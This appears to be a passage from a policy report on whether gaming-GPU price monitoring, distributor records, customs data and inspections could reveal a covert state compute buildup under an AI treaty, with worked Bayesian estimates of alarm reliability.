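| Survey in 2026 | Cheapest RTX 5090 | Average of the six months before | Price above average |
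|---|---|---|---|
| February | $3,500 | $2,560 | 37% |
| April | $3,700 | $3,000 | 24% |
| July | $3,980 | $3,610 | 10% |
| August | $4,900 | $3,740 | 31% |
| September | $6,890 | $3,980 | 73% |
| October | $9,400 | $4,530 | 108% |

The alarm would probably have sounded around February, stopped in spring and sounded again in September. By August, the RTX 5060, both versions of the RTX 5060 Ti and the RTX 5070 were also 33 to 40 percent above their average prices. Two of those cards have only 8 GB of memory, so AI buyers are an unlikely cause.

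The rule can also miss a steady rise. A price that climbs 9 percent every month nearly triples in a year but is never more than about 28 percent above its six-month average (own calculation).

### What an alarm does to the odds

How often a price alarm would be right depends on three numbers. The hit rate is the chance that the alarm sounds when a covert buildup is under way, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it sounds when none is. The prior probability is how likely a buildup was before anyone looked at prices. All three must cover the same period, here one quarter.

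With a prior of 2 percent, a hit rate of 20 percent and a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, a covert buildup would be under way in 20 of every 1,000 quarters, and the alarm would sound in 4 of those 20. It would also sound in 147 of the other 980, so only 4 of the 151 alarms, or 2.6 percent, would be right.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation as a formula:

Probability after an alarm = (prior × hit rate) ÷ (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

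The absence of an alarm is just as uninformative. Of the 849 quarters without an alarm, 16 have a buildup, so the probability of a buildup falls from 2 percent to 1.9 percent.

The table changes the assumptions. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

| Prior | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 15% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 100% | 15% | 12% | 0% |
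| 2% | 20% | 1% | 29% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 38% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| 20% | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a buildup. That factor is 1.3 in the first row and 30 in the fourth. Making the hit rate five times higher raises the factor as much as making the false-alarm rate five times lower. But the false-alarm rate is more worth improving, because a hit rate of 20 percent can rise fivefold at most, while a false-alarm rate can in principle fall much further. Even if an alarm never missed a buildup, 88 percent of its alarms would be false if it also sounded in 15 percent of ordinary quarters.

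The prior matters as much in the calculation, but it cannot be estimated from price data. An analyst who suspects a particular state for other reasons might start at 20 percent, and the same weak alarm would then raise the probability to 25 percent.

### Price spikes since 2017

The assumed false-alarm rate of 15 percent is based on the history of graphics card prices, which have spiked five times since 2017. Each spike has a widely accepted cause.

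Mining caused the 2017–2018 spike, and an export rule caused the October 2023 spike. During the 2020–2022 boom, TechSpot (2021) tracked completed eBay sales of new cards and found a price peak in May 2021, which it tied to cryptocurrency. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce And AMD Radeon Graphics Card Prices Drop Again Approaching MSRP* cites the German site 3DCenter for the height of that peak in German and Austrian shops. AleksandarK's *AMD GPU Prices Fall Below MSRP in Europe* describes how prices later fell while mining became less profitable.

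In early 2025, the RTX 5090 sold for an average of $4,222 on eBay, according to TechPowerUp, because few cards had reached the shops. Most outlets attribute the 2026 price increases to the memory shortage. The Next Web reports that Asus and Gigabyte raised card prices twice that year and blamed memory for the January increase.

| Spike | Accepted cause | Size | Would the rule have sounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
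| 2017–2018 | Mining | One card up 88% in Russia | Probably |
| 2020–2022 | Mining, with pandemic demand and scarce parts | RTX 30 cards 218% above list price at the peak | Probably, in 2021 |
| October 2023 | US export rule and hoarding | RTX 4090 about 50% above launch price in China | Yes in China, no in the United States |
| Early 2025 | Thin launch supply | RTX 5090 111% above list price on eBay | No, the card had no six-month average yet |
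| 2025–2026 | Memory shortage and AI demand | RTX 5090 up from $2,500 to $9,400 | Yes, twice |

That makes about five alarms in the 40 quarters from 2017 to 2026, or 13 percent. Five events are too few for a precise rate, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 27 percent (own calculation).

The true rate is probably above 13 percent. The tally includes only spikes big enough to make the news, and it counts each alarm only in the quarter it starts, even if it lasts longer. An analyst who watches more prices will also get more alarms. TechSpot follows 140 price series, covering 14 cards in ten countries. If each series had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a quarter, there would be at least one in 75 percent of quarters. The series move together, so the real figure would be lower, but prices do sometimes jump in a single country. TechSpot (2026) found that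 the price of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti rose 46 percent in India between November 2025 and February 2026, against 21 percent on average.

An analyst could reduce false alarms by ignoring every spike with a known cause. With that screen, the rule would have produced no false alarms in the 40 quarters on record, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of either 1 or 7 percent per quarter.

However, screening also misses any state that buys during a mining boom or a memory shortage. The rule would have ignored Sberbank's purchases in 2017, for instance, because newspapers blamed miners for the shortage. News outlets name a cause for nearly every spike, often within days, so a lack of unexplained spikes partly reflects how readily journalists find explanations.

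Keeping alarms that sound during a memory shortage would not help either. If the shortage is enough to set off the alarm by itself, the alarm sounds whether or not a state is buying, so the probability of a buildup stays at 2 percent.

### Why nobody can measure the hit rate

To measure a hit rate, an analyst needs known cases and a count of how many the method found. Koopmanschap and Barten cite such a test of a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. Among sites whose location and power were already known, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This gives a hit rate, but the sample is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this one analysis.

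Nobody has a list of covert gaming GPU buildups to test a price alarm on. No agreement limiting AI computing power is in force, so there are no breaches to study. Even under such an agreement, an undiscovered buildup would look the same as no buildup, and the only known cases would be those that had been caught. Sberbank's purchases are the closest thing to a test case, but the bank has never said how many cards it bought.

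The best substitute is an estimate of how often a purchase of 30,000 cards would push the price past the threshold. The table uses the price-impact formula and assumes that the buyer buys all the cards in one quarter, that the price was steady beforehand, and that the sum of the two elasticities is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 3.

| Alarm threshold | 100,000 cards normally sold in a quarter | 200,000 | 400,000 |
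|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

At the 30 percent threshold, the chance that the state's purchase itself sets off the alarm averages about 7 percent over the three market sizes. The hit rate is higher because ordinary causes can also set off the alarm during a buildup. If they do so in 15 percent of quarters, with or without a buildup, the combined rate is 21 percent, close to the assumed 20. So about three-quarters of the alarm's "hits" would have nothing to do with the state's purchase.

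This also shows how optimistic the 38 percent example is. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an alarm would rarely coincide with a purchase by chance, so the purchase itself would have to trigger the alarm 29 percent of the time. If that figure were the table's 7 percent instead, the hit rate would be about 8 percent, and an alarm would raise the probability of a purchase to 14 percent.

A government could measure part of the hit rate directly by secretly buying 30,000 cards and checking whether its analysts noticed. The cards would cost about $48 million at the RTX 4090's launch price, some of which the government could recover by reselling them. It would have to repeat the test, because one result would be weak evidence about another year's market.

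### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold would catch more buildups. With a 10 percent threshold, the purchase alone would trip the alarm half the time, averaged over the three market sizes, compared with 7 percent of the time at the original threshold.

But ordinary price movements would set it off more often too. Windows Report's *RTX 5090 and RTX 5070 Ti Prices Surge* (2026) lists average price changes for 14 cards between November 2025 and February 2026. Ten rose more than 10 percent, four more than 20 percent, and only the RTX 5090 more than 30 percent. In the calmer months from April to July, the RTX 5090 was the only card that rose more than 10 percent, according to TechSpot. It is also the card an analyst would watch most closely. Its American price was at least 10 percent above its six-month average at every survey in the first table, so an alarm set at 10 percent would have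 sounded all year.

If the false-alarm rate at a 10 percent threshold were 50 percent, which is a guess, the hit rate including coincidences would be 75 percent. An alarm would then raise the probability of a buildup from 2 to 3 percent. In 1,000 quarters, the analyst would catch 15 of the 20 buildups instead of 4, but would have 490 false alarms instead of 147. The choice of threshold therefore mostly affects how many alarms the analyst has to investigate, and has little effect on how likely each one is to be right.

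In July 2026, the RTX 5090's price was 10 percent above its average. A hidden purchase that raised the price by another 15 percent would have brought it to 27 percent above average, just short of triggering the alarm. Two months later, the alarm would have sounded without any hidden purchase.

### Would the alarm come before the cards are installed?

Shop prices can lag well behind changes at the distributor. In 2026, a price rise did not reach shops until August because they were still selling older, cheaper stock, which slow sales had made last longer.

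Suppose a state buys 30,000 cards from distributors at an even pace over 13 weeks, and shop prices take a month to respond. The rule takes another four weeks to trigger the alarm, so it goes off after eight weeks. By then the state has about 18,000 cards. If its servers were ready and the cards ran at 10 percent of their rated speed, they could reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days.

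The analyst has more time if the state converts its cards. At the rate the Chinese factory manager claimed for December 2023, about 4,000 cards a month, fewer than 8,000 would be converted when the alarm sounded.

Shortening the wait from four weeks to one would bring the alarm forward to week five, when the state has about 11,500 cards, but more short price jumps would also trigger it. Either way, the analyst needs daily prices. TechSpot's surveys were up to three months apart in 2026, so they could miss a spike entirely.

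### A buyer who knows the rule

A state could work out how much it can buy without setting off the alarm, because the prices are public and the formula is simple. If the elasticities add up to 1 and shops normally sell 200,000 of a top model in a quarter, buying 60,000 cards would raise the price by 30 percent. A state that wanted 30,000 could buy them in one quarter and stay well below the threshold. If buyers and sellers reacted less to price, it could split the order across several models or buy over a longer period.

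A state could also time its purchases to avoid the alarm. The rule cannot apply to a newly launched card for half a year, because the card has no six-month average price, and high prices and shortages are expected in those months. The RTX 5080 with 24 GB of memory, reportedly planned for 2027, would give a state such an opportunity. A glut like that of 2022 would be even better for the state, because cards would be cheap and prices already falling.

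If a state bought only in quiet markets, the hit rate could fall below the false-alarm rate, and an alarm would then be evidence against a buildup. For example, with a hit rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, an alarm would lower the probability of a buildup from 2 percent to 0.7 percent.

Keeping the threshold secret would help a little, since a cautious buyer would have to stay below the lowest threshold it thought likely. That would slow the buildup but make the purchase harder to see. A state could also spread rumours of a coming shortage to set off false alarms until analysts stopped taking the alarms seriously.

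### Why watch prices anyway?

Watching prices takes little money or work. Tom's Hardware already publishes a free index for shoppers that lists the lowest price for each graphics card. An analyst would mainly need a program to save such prices from several countries every day, and some time to check the results.

An alarm can also be useful without being proof if the response to it is modest. An analyst could ask distributors about unusually large orders of one model, ask board makers whether they had raised prices or cut deliveries, and look for stripped circuit boards on second-hand sites. Baker and colleagues similarly expect open sources, such as news reports and social media posts, to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A price alarm does not show which site to inspect, so the inquiry would have to start with the sellers.

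How much work the alarm saves depends on its error rates. With a 2 percent prior probability of a buildup in any quarter, investigating quarters at random would take about 50 inquiries for each one that coincided with a buildup. Investigating only after alarms would take about 38 if the alarm had a 20 percent hit rate and a 15 percent false-alarm rate. With rates of 30 percent and 1 percent, it would take fewer than three, but the alarm would still miss 70 percent of buildups. These counts assume that every inquiry during a buildup succeeds, which is optimistic when the buyer has used front companies.

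An alarm with a 2.6 percent chance of being right justifies a few phone calls to distributors, but not accusing a state or asking it to open a building to inspectors.

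## What could market monitoring add to other ways of finding hidden computing power?

Price monitoring cannot identify buyers, so it is most useful alongside sources that can lead to a buyer or a building, such as a distributor who can name the buyer of 5,000 cards. Published proposals for verifying AI agreements rely heavily on such sources, but most of these proposals were written with data-centre chips in mind.

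### What the published proposals cover

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and sort the policies by whether they aim to stop the misuse of monitored chips, bring new chips under monitoring, or find hidden chips. Their three tables have 34 rows, from tamper-proof cameras to export controls on chip-making equipment, and none covers retail prices. The closest are the detection of illegal chip trade and financial intelligence, which each appear in only two proposals, compared with seven for on-site inspectors and six for satellites.

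For data-centre chips, there are better records than prices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research institute, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Nobody seems to have a similar count for gaming GPUs, which are sold to millions of buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. But if the agreement leaves out gaming GPUs and shops keep selling them untracked, a state can add to its stockpile every month, so inspectors have to keep searching.

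In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They expect intelligence agencies and data-centre inspections to notice quickly if a state used such chips on a large scale. They also doubt that enough consumer GPUs exist for a dangerous stockpile, and argue that a buyer becomes easier to notice as its share of sales grows.

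Whether enough cards exist to matter depends on the treaty's rules. If makers sell 200,000 of a top model per quarter, as assumed earlier, and each card is as fast as an RTX 4090, a year's sales equal about 267,000 H100s. That is just over 1 percent of the chips Epoch AI counted. The exemption looks reasonable if the rules follow the frontier of AI, as Aarne and Petrie want, but 30,000 cards are more than enough under the fixed training limit in the Scher draft.

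Baker and colleagues are more worried, warning that a violator able to use thousands of scattered consumer devices would undermine the checks built into AI chips and the monitoring devices attached to them. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work might still uncover the violation, because so many people would have to take part. A warehouse of gaming GPUs would escape the same technical checks while involving far fewer people. Baker and colleagues also point out that a violator will pick the route least likely to be discovered, so an unwatched market in gaming GPUs could weaken an otherwise strict agreement.

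### What each method would see

The table compares the main methods with price monitoring for a stockpile of 30,000 gaming GPUs. The counts are from Koopmanschap and Barten's tables.

| Method | Proposals out of 8 | What it could show that prices can't | What prices could show that it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 6 | Where a site is, above about 10 megawatts | Buying for small sites, before anyone installs a card |
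| Power data | 5 | A constant load at an address | Buying while the cards are still in boxes |
| Customs data | 2, as part of detecting illegal trade | The importer, the quantity and the route | Buying that crosses no border |
| Financial intelligence | 2 | Who paid | Buying in cash or through shell companies |
| On-site inspections | 7 | Which machines are there and what they run | Buying for a site nobody has thought to inspect |
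| Whistleblowers | 5 | Who ordered the buildup and why | Buying by people who keep quiet |

Finding hidden computing sites by satellite depends on spotting their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators usually choose air-cooled chillers, which are also found on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. Splitting 30,000 RTX 4090s evenly across ten sites would put about 1,000 H100-equivalents at each.

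Splitting the stockpile this way does nothing to hide the purchase, because thirty thousand cards put the same pressure on prices whether they go to one building or ten. Price data is weak evidence, but using smaller sites doesn't make it weaker.

Power data has a similar problem with small sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with their own devices, then estimate a site's computing power from its electricity use. If a government assumed that a gaming GPU site used H100s, its estimate would be nearly twice the site's real computing power, because gaming GPUs use more electricity for the same work.

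A state could also claim that the site was a cryptocurrency mine. Mines draw steady power day and night, as AI sites do, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that US officials had identified 137 mines in the United States. Racks of gaming GPUs would make the claim more convincing. But Baker and colleagues note that anyone can check mining results quickly and with almost complete certainty, so an inspector could ask the operator to prove which coins the site had mined.

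Whistleblowers are most useful when purchases are spread across many small buyers, which is the buying method hardest to detect from prices. Suppose 300 helpers each buy 100 cards in small lots, and each has a 1 percent chance of talking. The chance that at least one talks is 95 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a ring of ten people (own calculation, with invented inputs). But the helpers may not know what the cards are for, and a tip about someone buying graphics cards for cash would sound like ordinary reselling. A reward might bring better tips. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties.

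Gaming GPUs could also report their own use. Wasil and colleagues cite Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate cards, gaming GPUs whose firmware and drivers detected Ethereum mining and slowed it down. These cards are the closest precedent for a gaming GPU that limits AI training, but a discouraging one, because Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one model in 2021 and the mining company NiceHash announced a full bypass in 2022. Aarne and Petrie add that recalling the consumer GPUs already sold would be impractical, so a state could still buy plenty of older cards after new restrictions took effect.

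### Records that name the buyer

The most informative records of gaming GPU sales are not public. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that tracing chips could work because even a classified programme will probably have bought them through traceable channels at some point. For gaming GPUs, that traceable purchase would most likely be from a distributor.

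| Record | What it shows | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop prices and stock | Scarcity of a model | Anyone |
| Public tenders | Buyer, model, number and often price | Anyone, where the state publishes them |
| Market-research sales panels | Units sold by model and country | Paying subscribers |
| Board makers' ledgers | Which distributor received which cards | The maker, or an authority that can compel it |
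| Distributors' ledgers | Which shop or company bought them, and how many | The distributor, or an authority that can compel it |
| Customs declarations | Exporter, importer, quantity and declared contents | Mostly customs authorities |
| Warranty registrations | Some owners' names and serial numbers | The maker |

Sales panels are the easiest improvement on price monitoring because they need only money. Research firms such as Circana and GfK collect sales figures from shops, and the London firm CONTEXT collects them from distributors. Panel data doesn't include the final buyer, but distributors' sales of a single model are what an analyst needs to tell a hidden purchase from a late shipment. The test would fail if a distributor sold to a front company off the books or didn't take part in the panel.

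Distributors' sales records could be much more useful than market monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors, if necessary, to document that a random sample of their consumer GPUs went to ordinary consumers. Suppose a state buys 30,000 of the 1.6 million top-model cards sold over eight quarters, a pace that would raise prices by less than 4 percent. An inspector who picked 160 of those 1.6 million cards at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the stockpile (own calculation). Buying more slowly would not help the state much, because the chance depends on its share of all the cards sold. If the state spread its purchase over every model on the market, the inspector would need to pick about 9,000 cards for the same chance.

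The sample of 160 would contain about three cards from the stockpile, but recognising them would be harder than picking them. If shops cannot name the buyer for a third of ordinary sales, some 50 other cards in the sample would be untraceable too. The method works best when a front company has bought from a distributor, since the card can then be traced to a firm with no shop and no obvious use for thousands of graphics cards. It would not catch cards that helpers bought in person at shops.

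Ledgers can also be falsified, and Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may be able to get companies under their jurisdiction to do this. A state could therefore hide its domestic purchases, but its purchases abroad would appear in ledgers it probably can't alter.

Customs declarations help only when cards cross a border, and many graphics cards are assembled in China. A Chinese ministry that took cards from a local factory would appear in no import record. For purchases elsewhere, the importer's name is useful, but little of this data is public. American import manifests are public for sea freight but not for air freight, which is how many expensive cards travel. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for a surge in imports beyond a region's known needs. This method is more promising for data-centre chips than for 30,000 gaming GPUs, which would not stand out among ordinary imports of PC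 parts.

Banks could flag unusual payments, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. A single $48 million order might stand out, but ten front companies that each spent $4.8 million would look like ordinary electronics traders. Warranty records are probably the weakest source, since many honest buyers never register their cards and a careful state would throw away broken cards.

### What tenders have shown about Chinese state buyers

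Outsiders have already learned a good deal about Chinese state bodies' GPU purchases from procurement notices. The CSET study *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs, in 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020.

In January 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. The United States had put the academy on an export blacklist in 1997. Reporters found the purchases in procurement documents, and the chips reportedly included models from Nvidia's GeForce RTX gaming line. The academy bought the chips from resellers in China.

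A year later, Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state entities had bought Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip under American export controls. Most orders were for a handful of chips, though Tsinghua University, a large buyer, bought about 80. The notices listed the model, quantity and supplier, but the suppliers were little-known traders and Reuters could not establish how they had got the chips.

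These purchases were far too small to move any price, so tenders are clearly better than market monitoring at finding small state purchases made in the open. They may be less useful for finding a covert buildup. American export rules bind the seller, and a Chinese university that published its order broke no Chinese law by buying. Under a treaty, the buyer's own state would be at fault and would have strong reason to keep the order out of the procurement system. The reported tenders also add up to a tiny fraction of 30,000 chips.

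Trade records can reveal larger shipments. In October 2024, Bloomberg used them to report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent about 1,100 advanced Dell servers, worth some $300 million, to Russia. That case involved Russia rather than China, and the records listed Russian trading companies as the importers, so they did not show who would use the servers. The end user would be similarly unclear if gaming GPUs were shipped through a front company.

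### From a price anomaly to a site

In an invented example, a state wants 30,000 top-model cards and buys 8,000 in a country where shops normally sell 40,000 a quarter. If the elasticities add up to 1, the cards' price there rises by about 20 percent. Their price rises less in neighbouring countries, and the price of cheap cards with little memory doesn't change.

An analyst can monitor the market without anyone's permission. For example, she might find no export rule, tariff or failed delivery that explains a GPU's price spike or shortage, then buy panel data showing that distributors' sales of the model have risen.

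She next questions the three distributors that supply most of the country. Two answer voluntarily, but the third refuses, so she needs a national authority with the power to demand its records. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue subpoenas in export-control investigations, and exporters must keep their records for five years. Such powers may not cover a purely domestic sale unless the country has passed a law to implement the treaty. The third firm's ledger shows 8,000 cards sold to a company that registered in the spring and has no shop or website.

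The authorities can then use customs data to trace the cards. Their own country's export declarations list only a trading company in a free port abroad. To learn where the cards went next, they need the free port's customs service to cooperate, either under an existing assistance agreement or under the treaty. This could be slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. Even at 10 percent efficiency, 30,000 RTX 4090s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit within two weeks, so an agreement meant to prevent such a run would need much faster cooperation.

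Suppose the free port replies that the cards went to a warehouse in the suspected state. The analyst can then examine one address instead of a whole country. Satellite images, which don't require the state's consent, might show new chillers or a new power line. The building's electricity records would help more, but they belong to a utility in that state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes electricity data as generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share.

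Entering the building requires the state's consent or a treaty right to demand access. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which one party can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. Wasil and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, but no member requested a challenge inspection in that treaty's first 25 years, so the right may be politically hard to use. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings by first asking for clarification, then carrying out a focused investigation, and only then demanding more intrusive checks. The ledger and the shipping records together might justify asking the state to explain the warehouse.

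If inspectors do get in, they can compare any serial numbers in the distributor's ledger with those on the cards in the racks. A match would tie the building to the purchase. Conversion would make this harder, because the serial number stays with the original board when a workshop moves the chip to a new one. The inquiry could also end much earlier, for example if the new company turned out to be supplying a chain of gaming cafés.
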